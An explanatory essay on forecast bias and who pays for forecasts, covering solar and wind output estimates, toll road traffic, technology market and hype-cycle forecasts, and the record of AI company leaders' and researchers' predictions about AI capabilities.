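These figures also come from a company with a stake in them. kWh Analytics sells insurance against underperformance, including a policy that guarantees up to 95% of the forecast P50, and reports of widespread shortfalls help sell it. The insurers behind the policy pay out less if the forecast is low. But they lose money if they misjudge a plant's real output, so the company has good reason to measure it accurately. The owners who supplied the data may also have been the ones most worried about their plants.

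### A high centre or a narrow range

A P99 can be too high because the P50 is too high or because the consultant underestimated the uncertainty around it. The kWh Analytics figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. The average P99 in its data was 87% of the P50, which implies an uncertainty of 5.6%, as in the example. If that uncertainty was right but true median output was 6.3% below the P50, the P99 would be only 1.2 standard deviations below the true median instead of 2.3. On a bell curve, output would then fall below the P99 in about 11.5% of years.

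The high P50 alone would therefore make these bad years more than 11 times as common as they should be, or about one in nine. For one in six years to be this bad, the real uncertainty must also be about a quarter larger than the consultants assumed. If the P50s had been right, the uncertainty would have to be 2.4 times what they assumed. The central estimate was therefore probably the main error, though this calculation applies the average shortfall to every project, and real shortfalls varied widely.

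kWh Analytics' *Solar Risk Assessment* (2022) also blames high P50s for the frequent P99 years. It reviewed nearly 9 gigawatts of proposed solar projects in 2021 and judged 85% of the P50s aggressive, but by the standard of its own model, which it also uses to price insurance.

### What government laboratories found

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US government funds, at first found only a small shortfall. *System-level performance and degradation of 21 GWDC of utility-scale PV plants* (Bolinger, Gorman and colleagues, 2020) reports that 411 large solar plants produced about 1% less in their first full year than the researchers' own model predicted. This doesn't directly contradict kWh Analytics, because the researchers had no access to the P50s that lenders saw, which could have been well above the model's predictions.

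The researchers found another set of developers' forecasts in the contracts with electricity buyers for 77 of the plants. These plants beat the output expected in the contract by 3.4% at the median and 6.3% on average. Developers often have to guarantee the output in such a contract, so they benefit from a low figure. Some contracts also pay less for output far above the stated figure, which limits how low developers will go. The comparison involves different samples, but it suggests that optimism alone doesn't explain solar developers' errors, since their forecasts were too high when a high figure brought in more money and too low when a high figure created an obligation.

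The laboratory found a clearer problem in later years. Output fell by 1.3% a year as the plants aged, whereas developers and investors commonly expected 0.5%. After ten years, a plant that began on forecast would be about 8% below it. One cause was an understandable mistake. The 0.5% figure is roughly the rate for the panels alone, but whole plants also lose output to failing inverters, stuck tracking motors and overgrown vegetation.

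First-year results have since worsened. Bolinger, Gorman and colleagues (2022) updated the analysis to cover 631 plants in *Plant-level performance and degradation of 31 GWDC of utility-scale PV*, and found that 61% produced less than the model predicted, with a median shortfall of 2.1%. They warned that this might reflect problems with the model as much as with the plants. Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues (2025) report in *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* that plants completed in 2022 had a median first-year output of 93% of the modelled figure, and that output across the fleet now declines by 1.6% a year.

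The laboratory's 7% shortfall is close to what kWh Analytics found, and unlike kWh Analytics, the laboratory sells no insurance. It also has no loan to obtain, so a payer's influence can't explain why its own model was too high. Seel and colleagues suggest that the causes were wildfire smoke, storms and a weakness of hourly models. The weakness is another case of the flaw of averages. A plant's inverters, which convert its power for the grid, have a maximum output. On a day of broken cloud, the panels can exceed that limit for some minutes even if their hourly average is below it, so an hourly model counts power that the plant loses. Consultants who use similar models will make the same mistake whoever pays them.

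Work published in 2026 also points to technical causes. *Quantifying Losses and Failure Rates in Large-Scale PV Fleets* (Fregosi, 2026) puts the gap between output and financial P50s at 5% to 8%, based partly on kWh Analytics' reports. Fregosi's employer, the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute, measured losses of 1.8% to 4.8% from idle inverters. Chaudhari and colleagues modelled a Californian plant and found that its lifetime output would be about 5% below the usual single-figure forecast, or 6.2% below it once they allowed for uncertainty about how often the grid would not take its power. They sell software for calculating such uncertainties.

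Many of these losses are skewed, as company profits are. PVPMC cites a group of projects whose median inverter uptime was 98% but whose average was 97%. A forecast that uses the median for a dozen such losses adds up a dozen small errors in the same direction.

### Wind farms

Wind developers have worried about high forecasts for longer, and for a while the problem seemed to be shrinking. Lee and Fields (2021), in *An overview of wind-energy-production prediction bias, losses, and uncertainties*, collected 63 estimates of the error in P50s and found that the average had moved steadily towards zero. Consultants had improved their instruments and begun to allow for effects they used to ignore. But the trend was not strictly statistically significant, and many of the estimates came from industry conference talks in which consultants reported on their own accuracy. When a source gave several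 errors for the same year, Lee and Fields kept the one closest to zero.

A direct test has now contradicted that result. *Biases in preconstruction estimates of wind plant annual energy production* (Hammond and Simley, 2026) compared 115 forecasts with confidential records from the owners of 94 wind farms. Hammond and Simley work at the same laboratory as Lee and Fields, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. After correcting for unusually windy or calm years, they found output 6.6% to 7.4% below the P50. Forecasts for wind farms completed since 2011, when the industry changed its methods, were not significantly better than earlier ones.

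The forecast range was also too narrow. The consultants put the long-term uncertainty at 7.5% on average, but the actual errors had a standard deviation of 11% to 13%. Wind farms should exceed their long-term P90 nine times out of ten, but did so only about two times out of three.

Most of that failure again comes from the high central estimate. With an uncertainty of 7.5%, a P50 that is 7% too high would by itself put output below the P90 about 36% of the time. The narrow range matters more at the P99. On a bell curve, the high P50 alone would raise the chance of falling below the P99 from 1% to about 8%, and an actual uncertainty of 12% would raise it to about 19%. A lender who relies on the P99 is therefore more exposed to a consultant's overconfidence than one who relies on the P90.

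Hammond and Simley found no meaningful difference between the 19 consulting firms they could identify, so a few firms skewing forecasts to please their clients can't explain the bias. Shared methods could, and so could pressure on every firm. UL Solutions' *Offshore Backcast Wind Energy Methods Validation* (2024) reports an average bias of zero across 30 offshore wind farms, but it is a consultant's check of its own methods. Offshore sites are different and the methods may well be good, but a consultant also has little reason to publish a test that its methods fail.

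### Toll roads

Traffic is harder to forecast than sunshine because the forecaster has to estimate how many people will want to make a journey, what they will pay to save ten minutes, and whether the government will widen the free road nearby. In *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009), Robert Bain, a former Standard & Poor's analyst, compared predicted and actual traffic on more than 100 privately financed toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. Traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, fewer than one project in five reached its forecast, and about one in seven had less than half the forecast traffic.

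Forecasts for ordinary roads don't tend to overestimate traffic. In 2005 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 183 road projects, most of them free to use, and found that traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast. Overestimation is evidently not inherent to traffic models. But the comparison doesn't prove that money distorts toll road forecasts, because forecasters for free roads don't have to estimate how many drivers will refuse to pay, which is the hardest thing to predict.

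Comparing toll road forecasts made for different clients avoids that difficulty. In an earlier study of 32 projects, published by Standard & Poor's in 2002, Bain and Michael Wilkins found that traffic reached 82% of the forecast when banks had commissioned it and 66% when others had, mainly companies bidding for the project. A bidder needs a high forecast to justify a high bid, while a bank gains nothing from traffic beyond what repays the loan and so prefers caution. The sample is small, but the gap is in the direction one would expect from the clients' interests. Even the banks' forecasts were well above the actual traffic, so the bidders' incentives can't be the whole explanation.

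### Deliberate overestimates and the winner's curse

Flyvbjerg argues that promoters of large projects often mislead on purpose. He reasons that honest errors would include both overestimates and underestimates, and would shrink as forecasters learned. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, he and his colleagues found that almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and that the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters who said they had been told to revise their figures until a project looked worthwhile.

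Persistent error is weaker evidence than the testimony, because a selection effect can produce the same pattern without any dishonesty. Suppose four companies bid for a toll road that will carry 50,000 vehicles a day. Each makes an honest forecast with a standard error of 20%, and the company with the highest forecast offers the most money and wins. The highest of four such forecasts will be about 21% too high on average, so the winner will expect more than 60,000 vehicles a day, and actual traffic will be 83% of that. Economists call this the winner's curse. It persists even as forecasters gain experience, unless bidders lower their bids to allow for it. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013 that something similar happens with public projects, because governments tend to build the ones whose forecasts happened to be too favourable.

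Experienced bidders seem to make some allowance for the winner's curse. Laure Athias and Antonio Nuñez studied 49 road concessions and found that companies bid less aggressively when they faced more rivals, as they should if they fear the curse. The curse also doesn't easily explain the forecasts made for banks. A consultant who looks at the winning project afresh hasn't been through the auction, so an honest forecast should be right on average, yet traffic was 18% below the banks' forecasts. Some consultants may have started from the winner's figures, and projects for which the bank's forecast was low may never have found a lender. The best test would be to check the losing bidders' forecasts, but companies rarely publish them. If those were also too high on average, the winner's curse couldn't be the only cause. Correcting forecasts using a reference class of past toll roads would help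 whichever explanation is right.

Australian investors have sued the firms that forecast traffic for toll roads. Promoters of Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel sold shares to the public using a forecast of about 60,000 vehicles a day. The tunnel opened in 2010, but fewer than 30,000 vehicles a day used it once drivers had to pay the toll, and its owner was insolvent within a year. Investors and the receivers sued the forecaster, AECOM, which agreed in 2015 to pay about A$280 million. Investors in Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel also sued its forecasters and settled, and the receivers of Brisbane's Airport Link claimed about A$2 billion from the engineering firm Arup.

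Because the Clem7 and Lane Cove cases were settled, no court decided whether those forecasts were dishonest, careless or unlucky. A consultant who pleases a bidder with a high forecast may win more work, but after the Clem7 settlement any firm signing a forecast for a public share offer had to consider that investors might later demand their money back.

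## Market forecasts and hype cycles for new technologies

Investors who bought shares in Australian toll roads could sue the firms that forecast the traffic because they had relied on the published forecasts. People who forecast the market for a new technology rarely face that risk. Their forecasts are often free and usually describe a year about a decade ahead, and few readers go back to check them.

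Research firms such as Gartner and IDC sell forecasts by subscription or by the report. Consultancies such as McKinsey publish many of theirs free to attract clients, and equipment makers publish forecasts of demand for their own products. Some buyers are companies deciding which technology to adopt, and they want accuracy. Others are suppliers, who would like large figures to quote to investors and customers, and Gartner sells research to both groups.

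Research firms also choose which markets to write about, and few people will pay thousands of dollars for a report on a market that is unlikely to grow. Picking the technologies whose prospects look best can make the forecasts too high on average even if every analyst is honest, as happens with the winner's curse in toll road auctions.

### How a market-size figure is built

The basic calculation is short:

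annual sales = potential buyers × adoption rate × yearly spending per buyer

Suppose a company makes soil sensors. If 20% of 10 million suitable farms buy them and each spends $500 a year, the market is worth $1 billion a year. If a forecaster sets each factor a fifth too high, at 12 million farms, 24% and $600, none of the assumptions looks outrageous, but the forecast is $1.73 billion, or 73% too high.

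Errors in the three factors add up this way when the same optimism makes all three estimates too high. If each estimate were equally likely to be a fifth too high or a fifth too low, independently of the others, the forecasts would be right on average.

The calculation also assumes that the product works. If the sensors have a 30% chance of never becoming reliable enough to sell, expected sales are $700 million, and the optimistic forecast is about two and a half times too high. A single market-size figure usually leaves out this bad case.

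Some headline figures give the total addressable market, which is what buyers would spend if everyone who could use the product bought it. For the sensors, this is $5 billion. It is not a sales forecast, and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) advises forecasters to distinguish it clearly from the revenue that companies receive.

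### The hype cycle

Gartner's best-known product, the hype cycle, predicts disappointment, which is unusual for a commercial forecast. Introduced in 1995, it is a curve showing how expectations of a technology change over time. It begins with an "innovation trigger", such as a laboratory result or a product launch. Publicity and a few early successes raise expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". Then early projects fail, some suppliers close, and the technology enters the "trough of disillusionment". On the "slope of enlightenment", the surviving suppliers improve their products and users learn what the products are good for. Mainstream companies adopt the technology when it reaches the "plateau of productivity".

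Each year Gartner places selected technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau. Gartner (2025) included AI agents and programmable money in its chart of emerging technologies. Gartner says clients use the charts to decide how early to adopt a technology, given their appetite for risk.

For an investor, the worst outcome is a technology that never leaves the trough of Gartner's hype cycle. Gartner can label a technology "obsolete before plateau", but the curve always rises after the trough, so a client who takes it literally will expect every disappointment to be temporary.

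The evidence that technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle is poor. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009, and compared three of them (tidal power, coal gasification plants and solar panels) with counts of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and wanted the curve to be based on a mathematical model, because without one it is hard to show that an analyst has misplaced a technology. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and also found inconsistencies. They thought the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery was worth keeping, but not necessarily the model itself. Few others have tested the hype cycle systematically, according to *Hype and Adoption of Generative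 Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025).

The investor Michael Mullany found that more than 50 of about 200 technologies on Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016 appeared once and never returned. Some of these may not have failed, because Gartner also renames technologies and drops those that have matured. But The Economist estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never recover.

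### Forecasts that help to create their markets

A technology forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Pollock and Williams (2010) spent several years observing Gartner's influence on people who buy and sell business software. They report in *The business of expectations* that this influence depended on the kind of judgement Gartner was making.

Gartner's categories had a strong and lasting influence. An English council that Pollock and Williams call Melchester wanted to buy a system for managing its dealings with residents, and it favoured a young supplier that nobody there had heard of before. Gartner's analysts hadn't heard of the company either, and when the council asked for advice, one of them said the proposal was not necessarily in the council's interests. The supplier replied that Gartner had no category for its product. Another Gartner analyst then met the company and was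 impressed, but the council dropped it anyway. Some council staff were already nervous about the supplier, so Gartner may only have confirmed their doubts.

Gartner's supplier rankings were also influential, though people argued about them more. The Magic Quadrant scores each supplier on "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". A supplier that scores well gets more attention from buyers, which helps it succeed.

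Forecast bias is harder to measure when the forecast itself affects the market. Suppose a market would reach $60 million without any forecast, and a research firm predicts $100 million. If the prediction attracts enough investment to raise sales to $80 million, the forecast will look $20 million too high, although the original error was $40 million.

Looser predictions about the future had only brief effects, and being wrong about them had few consequences. At an industry conference, a Gartner analyst reviewed his own old predictions before more than 200 people. In 1996, about ten years earlier, he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001, and few in the audience thought this had come true. He had also expected Western Governors University, an online institution, to have a dramatic impact on higher education, and the audience laughed when he brought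 it up. Pollock and Williams count this prediction among the failures, but the university now has more than 150,000 students, so the analyst was perhaps wrong mainly about the date.

### Four famous forecasts

In 2010 Hans Vestberg, chief executive of the network equipment maker Ericsson, told shareholders that there would be 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Dave Evans of Cisco, which also makes network equipment, published the same figure in a 2011 white paper, calculated from a population of 7.6 billion with 6.58 devices per person. The research firm IoT Analytics put the actual number in 2020 at 21.7 billion, or about 2.8 per person. Evans had the population nearly right, so almost all of the error came from overestimating the number of devices per person.

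Ericsson and Cisco both stood to sell the equipment that would connect these devices. But Gartner, which makes no equipment, overestimated by about the same proportion. In 2013 it predicted 26 billion connected devices in 2020, excluding computers, tablets and phones, and IoT Analytics later counted 11.7 billion such devices. Cisco's and Gartner's forecasts were each a little over twice the outcome, although Gartner had two more years of data. The comparison is rough because firms define a connected device differently. Gartner's analysts may also have been influenced by the 50 billion figure or by the equipment makers among their clients.

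After Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, several firms published forecasts for the metaverse, a loosely defined set of shared virtual worlds. In February 2022 Gartner predicted that a quarter of all people, or about 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026. Roblox, one of the largest virtual worlds, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025, so even on a generous definition, reaching Gartner's figure would take about 13 platforms of that size. McKinsey estimated in June 2022 that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion by 2030, and the bank Citi had already put the total addressable market at $8 trillion to $13 trillion. Neither of these two forecasts has reached its target date.

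Carmakers made the boldest short-range forecasts about driverless cars. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial service in 2021, but in 2022 it closed the venture developing them. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025, with an employee in each car. In March 2017, Intel agreed to pay about $15 billion for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Three months later, it published a forecast it had commissioned from the research firm Strategy Analytics, which predicted that driverless vehicles would create a $7 trillion market by 2050. Yet RethinkX, a think tank that doesn't sell cars, was even more optimistic, predicting in 2017 that by 2030 autonomous electric vehicles would account for 95% of the miles Americans travel by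 car.

The best-known forecast that was too low was for mobile phones. Most retellings seem to go back to a 1999 article in The Economist, which says that AT&T asked McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones the world would have by 2000. McKinsey noted the heavy handsets, weak batteries and high prices, and answered about 900,000. Many later versions say the forecast covered only the United States, which had about 109 million subscribers at the end of 2000. McKinsey's report doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't check which market it meant or whether it gave a range. According to The Economist, the forecast persuaded AT&T to leave the business, though the company's break-up in 1984 also gave its mobile licences to regional firms. AT&T paid about $11.5 billion to return to the business in 1994.

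McKinsey's client needed the forecast for an investment decision, so neither the firm nor the client had an obvious reason to want a low number. The more likely cause of the low forecast is that McKinsey judged the market by the phones of 1980. Market-size calculations treat price and adoption as separate factors, but a falling price brings in more buyers, so a forecaster who doesn't foresee the price drop will also underestimate adoption.

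Four cases that people remember for being so wrong can't show that forecasts are too high when sellers publish them and too low when a cautious client commissions them in private. If forecasters made 1,000 honest predictions, of which 10 turned out far too high and 10 far too low, a critic of hype could fill an article with the first 10 and a believer in technology could fill one with the other 10. Private forecasts are also less likely to become famous, whichever way they err. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on hand-picked examples of this sort.

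### What larger samples show

Checking every prediction on a list avoids some of this selection. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examines the markets for all 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the magazine *Technology Review* chose in four lists between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to assess. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion, mostly by 2015, and 14 had less than $100 million. The lists also omitted eight technologies whose sales passed $10 billion, including smartphones and cloud computing.

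The magazine's editors chose these technologies after consulting experts, and no supplier commissioned the lists. Funk blames the editors' focus on university science. So forecasters can be much too hopeful about particular technologies even when no client is paying them, although the magazine belongs to a university that does such research. The sales figures come from market research firms, some of which also sell forecasts. Funk argues that private companies choose better because investors punish their mistakes, but the examples, such as Apple and Amazon, are famous successes.

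The largest study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen but worse at predicting when, which fits the cases of driverless cars and online universities. However, a count of early and late errors doesn't show which were larger, and a forecast can be right about when a product arrives and still exaggerate its sales.

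Such studies also leave out vague forecasts, so a forecaster who avoids dates and numbers can't lower the average. New Space Economy describes a related 2012 report for the US Defense Department, whose analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that technologists and futurists rated 100 forecasts published by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967 and judged fewer than half to be good and timely. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) used an easier standard and found that 81% of a set of forecasts from the 1990s were at least partly correct.

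Forecasts of energy costs have tended to be too pessimistic. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from the European Commission's research news service, describes a study that compared expert surveys with four statistical models. The researchers made forecasts from past dates, up to ten years ahead, and checked them against 2019 costs. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. But the median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, so progress was faster than both past data and expert opinion had suggested.

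Curve-fitting can produce low forecasts too. Analysts often assume that adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows that the standard ways of fitting one tend to underestimate the final level, sometimes even when adoption has reached 30% of it. Wagenvoort's improved method draws on 120 adoption histories, all of technologies that completed their curves. Those that failed early are missing, and a forecaster can't yet know whether a new technology will fail early.

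None of these studies isolates the effect of payment. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of each forecast, including the type of publication, and found that forecasts in government documents came true about as often as others. But the type of publication is not a reliable guide to who paid, because a government can pay for a forecast and a company can pay for one without being named in the report. Nobody seems to have published the most useful comparison, which would set one research firm's commissioned forecasts against its subscription forecasts of the same markets, made in the same year with the same definitions.

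An easier first step would be to use the spreadsheets released with the 2012 Defense Department report, which list every forecast, its source and how the analysts judged it. A researcher could go back to the source documents and record who paid for each. That would show whether paid forecasts were more often wrong, or wrong in one direction. It probably couldn't show whether they gave failure too low a probability, since long-range forecasters seldom state one.

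## What AI companies have predicted about AI capabilities

The leaders of AI companies often publicly predict what their systems will soon be able to do, as carmakers did with driverless cars. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, and predicting rapid progress helps justify the expense. One would therefore expect them to predict faster progress than actually occurs.

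Whether that error hides a bad outcome depends on who relies on the forecast. For investors, the bad outcome is that AI improves slowly or that customers won't pay enough for it. *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey from November in which a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were investing too much in AI. For the public, the bad outcome may be that AI improves too quickly for governments and workers to prepare. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

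A company that predicts human-level AI in two years can therefore look careless with its investors' money but very concerned about how its products affect society. If human-level AI takes ten years, the investors may be ruined, while the public will only have prepared too early. The public may suffer most of the harm if a cautious forecaster says 30 years and human-level AI arrives in two.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

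*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

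That error may matter more over longer periods. If leaders are at most a year late however far ahead they predict, something they promise in three years will arrive within four. But if what they predict can take three times as long as they say, it could take nine. Eighteen months of results aren't enough to tell which is right, and the difference matters a great deal to an investor whose money will last five years.

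Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a standard test of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasts of programming ability were also too low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Most forecasters expected the horizon for an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so by April.

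The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. The previous year's median was slightly earlier, at 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

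Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract the researchers most optimistic about their field. If the 2023 survey did, a more representative group would have given even later dates. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In that survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116.

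Todd chose which forecasts to score and included his own. Critics had accused him of believing company hype, so he had some incentive to conclude that the companies were nearly right. But the test scores are public, and the misses are so large that choosing different questions would not easily reverse the result.

### Experts inside and outside the industry

The best comparison between people with and without a stake comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, set up in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, including technical staff at leading AI companies, and from superforecasters and the public. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought AI would reach 90%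 by then, but it did so about four years early.

The heads of the leading AI companies predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. The panel's "rapid" scenario was the closest match to those claims, and the average expert gave it a 23% chance. The average expert also gave a 28% chance that progress would nearly stop. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

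Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. If a stake in AI made people overestimate it, the industry experts should have predicted faster progress than the academics. The test is imperfect because the industry group includes people who work outside the companies that train the most capable models, but it suggests that working in the industry doesn't by itself produce the forecasts that chief executives make.

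Chief executives may exaggerate in public while their staff answer a survey honestly, just as stock analysts issue generous ratings but careful earnings forecasts. Self-selection could also explain the gap, since few people would found or run an AI company if they thought its goal was decades away. Or the executives may have known more, which has become more plausible since 2025 because progress has been much closer to their forecasts than to the panel's.

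### A scenario that was slightly too fast

Some of the boldest forecasts came from people who don't sell AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario.

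*AI 2027* contains many dates and numbers, so its predicted pace can be compared with real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July 2026. A year of events in the story would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

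The scenario's predictions were too high on some measures and too low on others. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Todd notes, Anthropic's was around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest company.

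The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' modal (most likely) year for superhuman AI. Their median dates were later, though many readers took 2027 as the date by which the authors thought superhuman AI was more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% over later decades. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The median is later because a new technology can arrive decades after the modal year but can't arrive before today.

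According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 when the AI 2027 scenario came out, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median later moved to the end of 2030. Several newspapers exaggerated how far the authors had pushed back their forecast because they compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median.

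The distinction also affects how to judge the 75% pace. In the scenario, AI overtakes human experts about two and a half years after publication. At three-quarters of that speed, this would happen after about 40 months, in August 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's median at the time and about three years earlier than Lifland's.

Even these forecasters have since found that they gave too little probability to a fast outcome. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given an effect this large a probability below 4%. This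 is only one surprise, and METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. But errors like this would leave the public unprepared, and forecasters can make them without being paid to.

Kokotajlo published forecasts before, during and after his time at OpenAI, so his record also offers a small test of whether a salary affects forecasts. His median for human-level AI was 2029 when he joined in 2022 and fell to 2027 by the end of that year. It was still 2027 in January 2025, several months after he had left. If being paid by OpenAI had moved his forecast earlier, one would expect it to move later again once the pay stopped. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person and because ChatGPT, which shortened many people's forecasts, also appeared in late 2022.

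### What company leaders said, and what happened

Leaders of AI companies rarely publish forecasts that anyone can score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions about AI, five of which it had settled by September. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Heads of AI companies made three of the four that failed. The table below adds some predictions that were more accurate and some that are still open.

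| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger, though coding agents sold well |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | His company and a team of mathematicians will solve a Millennium Prize Problem within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI published its AI's solution to the problem after about 20 months |
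| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Missed for code in general; Amodei said in October 2025 that it was true at Anthropic |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | AI will produce novel insights in 2026 | Correct |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI will beat humans at almost everything by 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | Superintelligence by 2030 | Open |

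All the predictions in the table that missed gave dates that were too early, as one would expect from people with a commercial interest in AI. Hassabis's and Amodei's predictions fit Todd's rule fairly well, because what they described did happen, at least in part, some months late. Musk's prediction fits less well, because a year after its deadline AI was better than nearly all mathematicians at some problems but still worse than most people at many practical jobs.

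Lists of failed predictions are poor evidence of bias. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes 44 statements, six of them by Musk and two each by Altman and Amodei. But it leaves out predictions that came true, so it has the same weakness as famous technology forecasts that people remember because they were wrong. It also includes three statements by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't sell AI and thinks it will probably kill everyone.

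The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and publicly grades all of them a year later. Of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Its publisher invests in AI companies, so these forecasts are commercially funded. But the 48% success rate doesn't show whether they are biased in either direction, because the publisher deliberately chooses bold predictions and attaches no probabilities to them.

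Scoring can also go wrong when a prediction depends on a condition. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what AI could do for health, poverty and government, and AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* judged in November 2026 that the world had come 18% of the way. That score hardly counts against Amodei's prediction, because he allowed five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI for the medical advances, and that period had barely begun.

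### How far to trust the leaders' record

Other predictions are too vague to grade. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, which can't be proved wrong. Fortune quotes him as saying he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks in the "not very distant future". That statement includes no date, no probability and no way of counting tasks, though an investor may take it as a forecast.

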